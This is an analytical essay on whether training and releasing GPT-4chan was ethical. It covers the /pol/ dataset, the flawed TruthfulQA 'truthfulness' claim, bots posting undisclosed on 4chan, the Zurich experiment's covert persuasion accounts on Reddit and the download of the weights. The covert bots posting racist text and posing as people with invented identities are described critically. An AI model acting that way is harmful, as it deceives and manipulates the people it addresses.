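# Was it ethical to train and release GPT-4chan?

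## The model, the board it imitates, and the case for training it

GPT-4chan is a language model that imitates the anonymous posters of /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the internet forum 4chan. The board has a reputation for racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher who explains AI papers on YouTube, built the model and announced it in a video on June 3, 2022. He introduced it as "the most horrible model on the internet".

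A language model is a program trained on text to predict what text comes next. Given an opening, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. To write, a computer picks one, adds it to the text and runs the prediction again. Training adjusts the model's weights, a long list of numbers that store what it has learned. Whoever has a copy of the weights can run or change the model without anyone's permission. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so people who want a model with a particular voice usually take an existing one and train it further on a narrower set of text. This is called fine-tuning, and it makes the model imitate the new text.

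Kilcher did three things that people have argued about since. He fine-tuned GPT-J, an openly available model with six billion weights, on about three and a half years of posts from /pol/. He let bots running the new model post on /pol/ as if they were people. He also put the weights on Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable AI models. The three acts should be judged separately, because many critics who accepted the training condemned the posting or the release.

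### The posts and the training

The text came from a research dataset of 3.3 million threads and 134.5 million posts, which Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues collected from /pol/ between June 2016 and November 2019 and released with *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020). Nobody could have gathered these posts later, because each new thread on 4chan pushes the least recently active one off the board, and the site permanently deletes it a week later. The team's software therefore checked /pol/ every five minutes and saved each thread once it had closed. Users need no account, nearly all of them post without a name, and the volunteer moderators do little. The researchers describe /pol/ as a containment board, meant to keep talk that is distasteful even by 4chan's standards from disturbing the other boards.

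They also measured how toxic the posts were, using Perspective, a Google tool that rates how rude or disrespectful a text is from 0 to 1. About 37% of posts scored above 0.5 for toxicity, and 27% scored above 0.5 for "severe toxicity", a rating that is less sensitive to friendly swearing. So most of the posts GPT-4chan learned from scored below the threshold. These scores may understate the board's toxicity, because its users have a coded slang that a general-purpose tool can miss. When the researchers extracted the main topics of discussion for each of the four years, an antisemitic slur was among the defining words every year.

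Papasavva and colleagues wanted other researchers to use the posts to study how disinformation and harassment spread from 4chan to the rest of the web, to study how the board had reacted to elections and attacks, and to train programs that detect hate speech. They also hoped the posts would be used to model slang and train language-processing algorithms. In a short ethics statement, they noted that posts are typically anonymous but that links to other services could expose some posters, said they had not tried to identify anyone, and added that the release did not breach 4chan's terms for automated access. They addressed the privacy of the people who wrote the posts, but not how a program that writes new posts in the same style might affect the people who read them.

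Kilcher described his procedure in a model card, which sets out a published model's training data, intended uses and limits. According to the card, titled *GPT-4chan* and posted under his username, ykilcher, he followed the standard fine-tuning guide for GPT-J and trained the model for one epoch, or one pass through the dataset. None of this was technically new, but the model imitated the board successfully. *Automated Trolling*, Annette Vee's case study of the episode, quotes Kilcher as calling the model "good, in a terrible sense" and reports his view that it had captured the board's mix of offensiveness, nihilism, trolling and distrust.

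In the model card, Kilcher proposed using GPT-4chan to study talk in anonymous communities and to detect toxic text. The detection method needs no new training. It compares the probability GPT-4chan assigns to a sentence with the probability the original GPT-J assigns to it. If GPT-4chan assigns a much higher probability, the sentence sounds more like /pol/ than like general text, so the gap can serve as a toxicity score. Kilcher called his first results promising, but the card's description of the idea gives no figures.

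Andrey Kurenkov, whose long account of the affair in The Gradient (2022), an online AI magazine, is mostly critical, pointed to four precedents for the proposal. These were research projects that trained or used models to generate hate speech so that detectors would have more examples to learn from. One of them, ToxiGen, has since become a standard test. Kurenkov granted that GPT-4chan could help such work and save researchers some time. But he complained that ToxiGen had openly weighed the harms of its method against the benefits, while he could find no sign that Kilcher had done so.

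Other critics accepted the training at least as fully. In *Decision to Post*, on Hugging Face, KCramer held Kilcher responsible for everything the bots had written, but could understand his decisions to build a model from 4chan data and to test it. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher who was among the first to object to the project, agreed in the same discussion that there was "nothing wrong" in making such a model and seeing how it behaves. She objected to the free access and the bots. Even the letter of condemnation that hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed later that month conceded that there can be a reasonable case for this kind of training.

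Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wrote that the company did not "advocate or support" the training, though he thought it useful for the field to learn what a model trained on such data could do. He gave no reason against the training apart from his dislike of the bots, and it is hard to find a strong one. The model could not insult other people until its text or weights left its maker's computer, which happened through the posting and the release. The purpose of the training is still open to doubt, because if nobody learned anything from the model, the training produced little besides a hazard. Kilcher's answer was that the model had produced a surprising finding.

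### The claim that the model was "more truthful"

Kilcher announced in the video that his model was "more truthful, yes more truthful, than any other GPT out there", AI Business reported in *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. He based this claim on one test. His model card uses the same test to make a narrower claim, that GPT-4chan "significantly" outperforms both GPT-J and GPT-3, the much larger model that OpenAI had introduced in 2020.

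*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because they believe something false, on subjects from health and law to conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. The researchers suggest that a model trained to imitate the web will repeat its falsehoods, and that a better imitator will repeat them more faithfully. Consistent with this, the largest model in each family tended to do worst, although larger models usually do better on other tasks. The researchers chose 437 of the questions by testing candidates on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right, so GPT-3 is easier to beat on this test than on one whose questions weren't selected this way.

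The test has a multiple-choice form, MC1, which gives each question one true answer and several false ones. In the original scoring, a program computes how probable the model makes each answer as a continuation of the question and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. The model is not asked to pick a letter, as the test's designers explained in a January 2025 post, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. The score is the share of questions for which the model's choice is true. The 2021 paper also describes a variant that divides the total probability of a question's true answers by the total probability of all its answers.

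GPT-4chan's reported score on MC1 was 0.225, which was higher than GPT-J's, and Kilcher advertised this advantage. But random guessing scores 0.226. The difference is less than one question out of 817, and the ordinary statistical error on a test of this length is about 0.015, so GPT-4chan's score is indistinguishable from chance. Lin and colleagues had published similar results nine months earlier. On multiple choice, no model they tested did significantly better than guessing, most did worse, and GPT-J did worse than a model from its own family with about a fiftieth of the weights. Nor did GPT-4chan beat "any other GPT" on this test, since InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human preferences, had already reached 0.285.

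In the card, Kilcher used "significantly" for differences that exceeded the standard errors of the scores, which is generally a looser rule than the one statisticians use.

How could a diet of /pol/ posts raise the score at all? Kurenkov's explanation in The Gradient is forgetting. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of text tends to overwrite some of what a model learned before, and on this test most of what a model can lose is misleading. Let $p$ be the share of questions that the model gets right before fine-tuning and $c$ the share that random choice gets right. Suppose that fine-tuning wipes out the model's preference among the answers on a fraction $\lambda$ of the questions, spread evenly over those it had right and those it had wrong, so that its choice there becomes as good as random. The new score is

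$$s = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda c = p + \lambda\,(c - p).$$

For a model that starts below chance, $c - p$ is positive, so any forgetting raises the score towards $c$ but never past it. A model that started at 0.20 and lost its preferences on half the questions would rise to 0.213 without learning anything true. The same forgetting would lower the score of a model that started above chance. Kurenkov drew the natural conclusion that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings of characters would have beaten GPT-4chan.

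He did not report trying it, so forgetting is the most likely explanation but has not been demonstrated. A model that had lost some popular myths and picked up others from /pol/ could have gotten the same score, and neither explanation would make the model more truthful.

GPT-4chan also did better than GPT-J on some measures that use written answers instead of multiple choice. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passes, as does a true remark about something else. They therefore scored informativeness as well. The smallest model in GPT-J's family gave truthful answers 43.6% of the time, against GPT-J's 26.8%, but answers that were both truthful and informative only 10.3% of the time, against 18.2%. Kurenkov suspected that GPT-4chan had also gained by rambling instead of answering the question, and added that the automatic judge used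 for such answers had probably never been exposed to text like /pol/'s.

A more generous reading is that the absurd result was the point. Delangue, in the thread that KCramer had opened, credited the work with "interesting insights into the limitations of existing benchmarks". Kilcher argued afterwards that he had meant to show that the test was flawed. Kurenkov knew of no place where Kilcher had presented it that way at the time, and the model card supports Kurenkov, since it presents the score as a point in the model's favour, straight after warning readers not to treat the model's outputs as truthful. Whatever Kilcher's motives, a model that spouts conspiracy theories and outranks GPT-3 on a truthfulness test is a memorable warning against reading such rankings as measures of honesty. The contribution was small, though, because the 2021 paper had already reported the below-chance scores,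 the lower scores for larger models and the credit given to evasive answers.

The test turned out to have another weakness, which was discovered independently of GPT-4chan. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed that a few simple rules about the answers could in theory pick the true one 79.6% of the time with the question hidden. The designers responded with a new version that pairs one true answer with one false one. They compared models on both versions and concluded that the old scores were probably valid. A later audit, *Judging by the Cover*, found that a simple statistical model could still distinguish true answers from false ones in the new version without the question, using six surface features such as length and the number of negations.

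### The same posts in a later experiment

Three years after the video, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provided better evidence that /pol/ posts can be worth training on. The researchers used the same dataset as Kilcher, but in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns language from a huge general body of text. They trained a series of models with about one billion weights each, keeping the amount of clean web text constant while raising the share of 4chan text from zero to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

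The researchers proposed that a model trained on very little toxic text has no clear internal representation of toxicity. A language model represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space of numbers, and because there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. A concept that is rare in the training data ends up overlapping with unrelated ones, so any attempt to suppress it damages them as well. In a toy network, the researchers found that a feature overlapped less with its neighbours as they added more data about it. In the billion-weight models, simple classifiers applied to the internal numbers could separate toxic from harmless text slightly better when the training data had included 4chan.

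They then tried to suppress the toxicity, chiefly by steering, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. They found the 30 parts of the network whose activity best separated toxic from non-toxic text, and worked out in which direction the activity differed. While the model wrote, they pushed the activity of those parts towards the non-toxic side at every step, using three different strengths. The table gives the toxicity of what the models then wrote, from 0 to 100, on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. The last column is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher loss means a more damaged model.

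| Training data and treatment | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
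| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, as expected. Under weak steering, its ToxiGen score dropped to 16.25, against 36.30 for the clean model, at almost the same loss. Strong steering lowered its score to 2.63 but raised its loss substantially, to 3.23, so the fair comparison is between models with similar loss. The 4chan model under medium steering and the clean model under strong steering had losses of 2.85 and 2.88. At those settings, the 4chan model did much better on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) and slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 against 13.33). The benefit of the 4chan data is therefore large on ToxiGen, but on Real Toxicity Prompts it depends on the strength of steering.

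The benefit also depends on the training method and the share of 4chan data. When Li and colleagues replaced steering with a common form of training on preferred and rejected answers, 10% 4chan data cut the ToxiGen score from 38.86 to 27.45, but with ordinary fine-tuning on good examples it cut the score by less than two points. Above 10%, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the clean model. The researchers treated 4chan as almost completely toxic, which the 37% figure from the dataset's creators does not support, and they warned that the best share for other models would have to be found by experiment.

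The study is enough to reject a blanket rule against training on /pol/, but it gives much weaker support for training GPT-4chan. Li and colleagues mixed toxic text into a much larger body of clean text early in training, then worked to suppress the resulting toxicity. Kilcher fine-tuned a finished model on /pol/ alone and did not suppress the toxicity afterward. The closest match to his model in their experiment is the untreated model trained with 4chan data, which wrote more toxic text than the clean model on both sets of prompts.

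## Posting on /pol/ with undisclosed bots

Kilcher started with one bot, which posted as an ordinary anonymous user under the Seychelles flag. It made about 1,500 posts in its first 24 hours, according to Input's *This AI posted on 4chan for days before being unmasked*. On the second day he ran nine more bots alongside it. He switched the Seychelles bot off after 48 hours, when many users had recognised it as a bot, then upgraded the bots and ran them for another day. The Next Web, citing his video, reported that the bots made more than 30,000 posts in about 7,000 threads.

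News reports differ on the number of bots. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) gives nine, while Mellor's *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (2022) counts nine additional bots, for a total of ten. Ten is almost certainly right, and Vice seems to have left out the first bot. In a reply to Kilcher's Reddit announcement, *This is the worst AI ever*, a viewer asked whether "the other 9 bots" had talked to the Seychelles bot. Ten bots making 1,500 posts each would also produce 15,000 posts, the figure Kilcher gave for the day when all of them were running.

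About one in ten posts on /pol/ that day came from Kilcher's bots. The board usually receives around 150,000 posts a day. The bots' 15,000 posts equal 10% of that, or 9% of the day's total if they came on top of the usual 150,000. Kilcher said "more than 10 percent", which would be true if the board was a little quieter than usual.

Users grew suspicious because one poster from the Seychelles seemed to be posting everywhere at once, and they opened threads to work out who it was. Some said it was a bot. Others suspected one or more government agents, a natural guess on a board that, according to *Automated Trolling*, sees federal agents as a constant threat. One user argued that the poster must be human because it had mentioned its wife. The best clue was that some replies were empty. Real users often post a picture without any text, so the model had learned to leave the text blank, but the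 bots could not attach pictures. Most users never realised that nine other bots were running, and users went on accusing each other of being bots after Kilcher had stopped. Kurenkov noted in The Gradient that even the users who guessed correctly did not bring up language models.

### The research-ethics objection

Oakden-Rayner described the episode in a mock proposal to an ethics board, the committee that must approve research on people at a university or hospital. In the proposal, a bot would post 30,000 discriminatory comments on a public forum "to see what happens", without telling the participants or asking for their consent, and the readers would include many minors and members of the groups under attack. On Hugging Face she added that sites like 4chan carry a known risk of radicalisation. She didn't say how many teenagers were exposed, and they can't easily be counted on a board without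 accounts, but anyone who posts on an anonymous public forum has to assume that some readers are under 18. Delangue called the posting "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said that Hugging Face would probably have tried to discourage it.

Deception alone would not have ruled the project out. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who run experiments on misinformation, have argued that some studies cannot work without it, because people who know they may see false news behave differently. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, they think researchers may disguise the purpose of a study and reveal it at the end, but must tell people at the outset that they are taking part in research, get explicit consent to use their data and take steps to avoid harming them. US federal rules allow a review board to waive consent altogether if the risk is minimal, the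 study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also explain the study to the subjects afterwards.

Kilcher's best case is on practicability, because you cannot find out whether people take a bot for a person if you have told them it is a bot. Still, he could have shown consenting volunteers /pol/ threads with some machine-written replies mixed in and asked them to spot the fakes, which would have answered much of the same question. The other conditions are harder to meet. He let the model post racist material unfiltered to an audience whose ages he did not know. His video disclosed the experiment, but a /pol/ user who had argued with one of the bots would learn of it only by coming across the video or news coverage.

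### The prank defence

Kilcher told Vice that he made YouTube videos and had no academic post, and he called the project "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He was not running the project for a university, so no ethics board had authority over it. He also revealed the trick himself and, Kurenkov reports, did not monetise the video. The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile* (2022) described the core of his defence as the claim that different rules apply to a YouTuber.

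The project did resemble research in some ways. Kurenkov read the public messages on Kilcher's Discord server, a chat forum for his followers, and found that an early goal was to write a paper on the results of releasing GPT-4chan on the board as a sort of Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Kilcher abandoned the paper during the roughly three months of development, but he logged the bots' exchanges with users and offered the logs to AI researchers who contacted him. Kurenkov found no discussion of harms or ethics in the written messages, though he acknowledged that people may have discussed them by voice.

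I doubt that calling the project a prank matters much, because that explains only why no ethics board reviewed it. The reasons for asking consent concern the people who encountered the bots, and they were the same people whether Kilcher was writing a paper or making a video. The prank defence also gives up the best excuse for the deception, since ethics boards tolerate some deceit because the public gains knowledge, and a prank offers entertainment instead. But people often play harmless pranks on strangers without formal approval, so the defence works only if this one was harmless, as Kilcher insisted it was.

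### Bots and vile language on /pol/

Kilcher told The Verge that "both bots and very bad language are completely expected on /pol/". He said users had not been affected beyond wondering why someone from the Seychelles was posting in every thread. He is right about the language, because anyone who opens the board has chosen to read abusive posts, and the bots added more of them.

His argument that users expected bots is weaker. If they had fully expected them, they would not have spent two days arguing over whether the Seychelles poster was a bot, a spy or a married man, and they would not have overlooked the other nine bots. Expecting some posts to be fake is also different from agreeing to be fooled by a particular person. The number of posts matters too. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher who writes for the International Committee of the Red Cross, conceded to Vice that the internet already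 has plenty of human trolls, but stressed that one person had been able to post 30,000 comments in a few days.

Kilcher also told Vice that his bots' posts were "by far the mildest, most timid content you'll find on 4chan". He gave no measurements, and the claim is hard to reconcile with his boast that the model had perfectly captured the board's offensiveness. A model trained to predict /pol/ posts should, if the training worked, write posts about as toxic as the average one. Someone could settle the matter by running his logs through Perspective, the tool that rated 37% of the original posts above 0.5 for toxicity, and comparing the results.

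The critics' best-known figure, that "maybe 20,000" of the 30,000 posts were toxic, is no better supported. It comes from Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont who wrote on Hugging Face as KCramer. She based it on four trials of the public demo, using harmless tweets as prompts, and counted three as bad. In the first trial, one of the replies was a single racial slur. In the third, a sentence about climate change led to a conspiracy theory about Jews.

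Four trials can support very little. Let $p$ be the true share of bad results. The standard exact method for a 95% interval finds the lowest $p$ at which three or more bad results in four would still have a 2.5% chance, and the highest $p$ at which three or fewer would:

$$4p^3(1-p) + p^4 = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.19, \qquad 1 - p^4 = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.99.$$

On 30,000 posts, that is between about 5,800 and 29,800. Even this range assumes that her trials resembled the bots' posting, which they did not. Her prompts were tweets, while the bots replied to /pol/ threads, which probably drew worse material out of the model, as she pointed out. But her trials could also overstate the share of toxic posts, because at least one trial returned several posts, and one bad post could make the whole trial count as bad. Suppose that each trial returned three posts and that each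 post had an independent 37% chance of being toxic, the board's own rate. Then the chance of at least one toxic post would be $1 - 0.63^3 = 0.75$, the same as the share of bad trials she saw. At a rate of 37%, the bots would have written about 11,000 toxic posts. Some of their posts were also blank.

Several viewers who tried the demo after Kilcher's Reddit announcement typed only a greeting and got white nationalism or a rant about immigrants, while someone who entered "The meaning of life" got an encouraging paragraph about finding happiness. The bots clearly wrote thousands of toxic posts, unless they were far milder than the board they imitated, but the figure of 20,000 is not a measurement.

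### Harm that nobody can trace

When critics spoke of harm, Kilcher asked for a concrete instance. Roman Ring, a research engineer at DeepMind, answered that the bots had "self-evidently" contributed to 4chan's echo chamber by amplifying and hardening its users' opinions. He added that it was "not impossible" that the bots had pushed somebody over the edge. Others argued that the demand was unreasonable. Jonathan Mannhart compared Kilcher to a man who likes polluting the air and asks to see a case of lung cancer that his smoke caused. Anna Rogers likened the effect of hateful posts on mental health to that of passive smoking, which does cumulative damage.

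The analogy shows that the lack of an identifiable victim doesn't mean there was no harm, but it doesn't show how much harm the bots did. We blame the individual polluter because studies have established what smoke does to lungs and roughly how much damage a given amount does. Ring had no comparable evidence for /pol/ posts, and "not impossible" is true of any single post by a human user.

/pol/ receives about 150,000 posts a day, or 55 million a year, so the bots' 30,000 posts equal roughly one in every 1,800 posts made in a year. If harm rises in proportion to the number of posts, the bots added about 1/1,800 to the harm the board does in a year. This is a rough upper limit, and it could still matter if the board does a great deal of harm. The added harm would be smaller if, as seems likely, one more post hardly changes a reader who has already seen a thousand like it.

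Some later evidence also points to small effects. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One version quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36, or 21 points. The comparison with /pol/ is loose, because Kalla's chatbot argued against people's economic views, while Kilcher's bots mostly repeated what readers were already hearing about Jews and immigrants. We also can't learn much from an average about the rare reader who might act on what he reads. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that a few days of incoherent posts changed many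 minds.

The best-documented effect is that users kept suspecting one another of being bots. One wrote, "I'm not even sure I'm not a bot anymore." Kilcher considered the continuing discussion a good legacy. Kurenkov's verdict seems about right to me. He accepted that the board was already full of bots and vile posts, but thought that Kilcher had still done some harm, and that doing even a little is wrong if the purpose is entertainment or provocation.

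### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The researchers behind a later experiment did consult an ethics board. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview to test whether AI could change people's minds. Users of this Reddit forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum had 3.8 million users, according to Ho (2025) in the Washington Post. For each post, the software wrote sixteen possible replies, a language model picked the most promising, and the team posted it after a delay. In some cases, another model had first guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions for this step, which falsely stated that the users had given informed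 consent.

The usual count of AI comments in the Reddit experiment is 1,783, as given in The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) counted 1,532 in the archive that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release. The archive covers 33 of the 34 accounts, which may explain part of the gap. In 43% of the archived comments, the AI claimed an identity or personal experience of its own. Examples in the moderators' announcement, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), include a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

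The researchers told the moderators that the university's ethics board had approved the study, and gave the approval number 24.04.01. According to the university, its committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. But the committee's opinions are only recommendations. The moderators also reported that the team had switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, and that the researchers were therefore responsible.

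Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The university at first gave the principal investigator a formal warning but defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. After the outcry, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish, and the university promised an investigation and stricter reviews. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen.

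Oakden-Rayner said that Kilcher's experiment would never pass an ethics board. She was probably right about his version, with its unfiltered racist posts, but the Zurich experiment with covert bots went ahead after review by a committee that identified the main problems in advance and had no power to make anyone fix them. Still, the review produced advice that people could later hold the researchers to, and the team checked every comment by hand before posting it. Kilcher's bots had neither safeguard, and in one day they wrote about a thousand times the Zurich accounts' daily average.

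Kilcher's bots spread more abuse than the Zurich accounts, but they betrayed less trust, partly because of the forum he chose. Members of r/changemyview come to have sincere arguments with other people, and the forum bans undisclosed AI. Its moderators work with researchers, so the team could have asked them first. The moderators said they would have refused, which is presumably why the team was reluctant to ask. /pol/ doesn't promise its users comparable sincerity, and Kilcher did not build profiles of individuals or aim arguments at them.

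The Zurich team argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The moderators replied that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone who had not agreed. Openly labelled bots can also produce useful results in live discussions. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports this effect even when users knew that the bot was an AI. Broadening a discussion is different from changing someone's mind, though, so a secret test of persuasion might still have found something an open one would miss.

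### The duty to disclose bots

European law now requires disclosure in many such cases. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems designed to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. According to the law firm CMS, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed some of the article's other requirements, but Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) confirms that most of the requirements took effect on that date.

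The rule did not exist when Kilcher ran his bots. If someone ran them in the EU today, it would probably apply, since they replied directly to people and, as the long argument over the Seychelles poster shows, were not obviously bots. The main doubt is whether a hobbyist running anonymous bots on someone else's website counts as a "provider", a term that better fits a company offering a chatbot to customers. Labelling the bots would have addressed only the deception, because users would still have been reading racist posts.

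## Releasing the weights and Hugging Face's restrictions

Kilcher switched off his bots after a few days, but he could not take back the weights once people had downloaded them.

Kilcher's Reddit announcement, posted as ykilcher, linked to the weights on Hugging Face, the code needed to run them, the dataset, and a website where anyone could try the model. The model card warned that the model would very likely produce racist, sexist, homophobic and antisemitic text. It strongly advised against real-world use unless the user understood the model's behaviour well and set strict limits on its scope, impact and duration. Kilcher held back the code that let the model post on 4chan. He told Vice that he had also limited how long the bots ran and how much they posted. Those limits follow part of the card's advice, but he set none on what the bots wrote.

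### From open hosting to a full block

In a June 8 tweet that The Gradient reproduces, Hugging Face researcher Lewis Tunstall confirmed that Kilcher had contacted the company before the release. At the time, the company was still building its gating feature, which makes people request access or accept conditions before they can download a model. Tunstall said Hugging Face "probably should have asked him to delay the release" until it had stronger guardrails. Kilcher seems to have asked only about the release, so Tunstall's account is compatible with Delangue's remark that the company would have discouraged the posting on 4chan if Kilcher had asked about it.

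Anyone could download the weights, and the page at first let visitors try the model in a browser. On June 3, the day of the video, Oakden-Rayner publicly asked Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, whether she knew about the model. Delangue replied on June 6, in the thread that KCramer had opened. He wrote that after "a lot of internal debate" the company had decided to keep the model up, provided that the model card and the video warned clearly about its problems and that the browser feature was disabled. He cited the TruthfulQA result as one reason, and also argued that the model would draw attention to the risks of such systems and help researchers analyse places like 4chan, whose posts already form part of the training data of some large models.

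Turning off the box achieved little. Kilcher's own website offered the same thing, and a user called smurtis pointed out in the thread that the weights were more dangerous because they let someone generate and spread posts automatically, as Kilcher had just done. Smurtis suggested taking the model down until the gate was ready. Delangue announced a rushed first version of the gate on June 7. The tech team in Paris had started on it as soon as they woke up, according to his tweet in Mellor's article. Vice reported the same day that he had confirmed a block on all downloads. Hugging Face later made the block indefinite. The AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quotes the company's explanation that it could find no licence or gate that would restrict the model to research.

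By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several of them had posted copies elsewhere and shared the links. In the Hugging Face thread, someone who wanted to experiment "for research purposes" complained of losing access, and another user replied with directions to a copy. The block therefore inconvenienced honest and dishonest users alike, and it could not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Restricting access from June 3 would have worked much better.

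Hugging Face improvised its restrictions on GPT-4chan. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), a study of how sites that host AI models police them, found that the company had no content policy covering such a case. Its terms of service let it remove anything that caused it concern, at its sole discretion, but gave no criteria for handling a model that was legal, clearly labelled and designed to sound like /pol/.

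### The demand for a concrete harm

Kilcher's challenge to show a concrete harm applied to the release as well as the bots. He asked Oakden-Rayner for a harm that resulted from the model being accessible and that nobody could have caused with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words". Anyone could already download both GPT-J and GPT-2, an older OpenAI model.

The challenge combines two demands, one of which is for proof that the release has already hurt somebody. Os Keyes, a PhD candidate at the University of Washington, rejected this demand in Vice because the harm was foreseeable. Keyes said that if they spent their grandmother's estate on gas station cards and threw them over a prison wall, nobody should have to wait for the first parolee to start a fire before calling it stupid. In The Gradient, Kurenkov drew a similar comparison with someone who releases a malware toolkit and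 declares it harmless a few days later because no attack has come to light. Both are right that people should judge a release by its likely consequences, especially when it can't be undone. The lack of known harm after four days is weak evidence anyway, because someone harassed by a bot would rarely know which model had written the messages.

Kilcher's other demand, for an example of harm that existing tools could not cause, is much more reasonable. Keyes' analogy works only if the prisoners had no other way to buy fuel, and people who wanted to automate abuse in June 2022 did have other tools. Kurenkov replied that GPT-J and GPT-2 could power a hateful bot, but somebody would have to train them first. Kilcher had outlined how to do that, published a finished model and linked to code for running it on a server. Kurenkov wrote that those steps are "not at all trivial for many people", even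 if programming the bot is the hardest part. He also took the download count as a sign of misuse, saying that academics doing research had clearly not made all the downloads. That may be true, but many of the other downloads could have come from curious viewers of a popular video.

Kilcher conceded that the effect of releasing more information "is never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant here. He argued that most websites require logins and that even 4chan had blocked him. He also told Vice that it was "quite hard" to make the model produce targeted text, and that it usually went wrong in odd ways. This is believable, because the model only continues text and was never trained to follow instructions, and it makes GPT-4chan a poor tool for a campaign that needs a consistent message. But someone who only wants to flood a forum with abuse doesn't need much control. Kilcher had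 done it alone, and Arthur Holland Michel asked Vice's readers to imagine a hundred people doing it together.

A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge defended the release on different grounds, arguing that sharing a model only tells people how to use mathematics for a certain purpose, and that whoever then uses it to hurt someone bears all the responsibility. But we often blame two people for one harm. A person who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is at fault even if someone else fires it. How much blame the supplier deserves depends on how likely the misuse was and how much the supplier contributed to it, so Kilcher's comparison with existing tools is relevant here too.

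### Marginal risk

The standard name for that comparison is now marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines it as the extent to which a model with public weights increases the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies already allow. Kilcher's defence depends on this test, and some of his critics helped develop it. Four of the paper's 25 authors (Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang, Arvind Narayanan and Joelle Pineau) had signed the public letter against GPT-4chan that Liang and Reich (2022) circulated. Other authors worked at Hugging Face and at EleutherAI, the group that made GPT-J.

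The method has six steps. An analyst names the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily people could defend against it, and states the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their two examples, open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, but a considerable amount in fake sexual images of real people, because people could fine-tune an image model on a particular victim and pass the model to users with no skill. They did not assess GPT-4chan, but their steps fit it well.

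The most plausible threat is trolls who can write a simple program but have never trained a language model. They might flood a forum with racist replies or pester members of a minority group. A government that wanted to do this could train a better model itself.

The existing risk was high in 2022. Human trolls were plentiful, and the real posts that GPT-4chan had learned from were free to download. A spammer could paste those posts into a forum without using AI. This comparison is harder for Kilcher's critics to answer than his list of swear words, because the original posts are at least as vile as the model's imitations. But GPT-4chan can respond to the conversation around it, unlike a copied post, and it gets past filters that look for duplicates because it writes new text each time.

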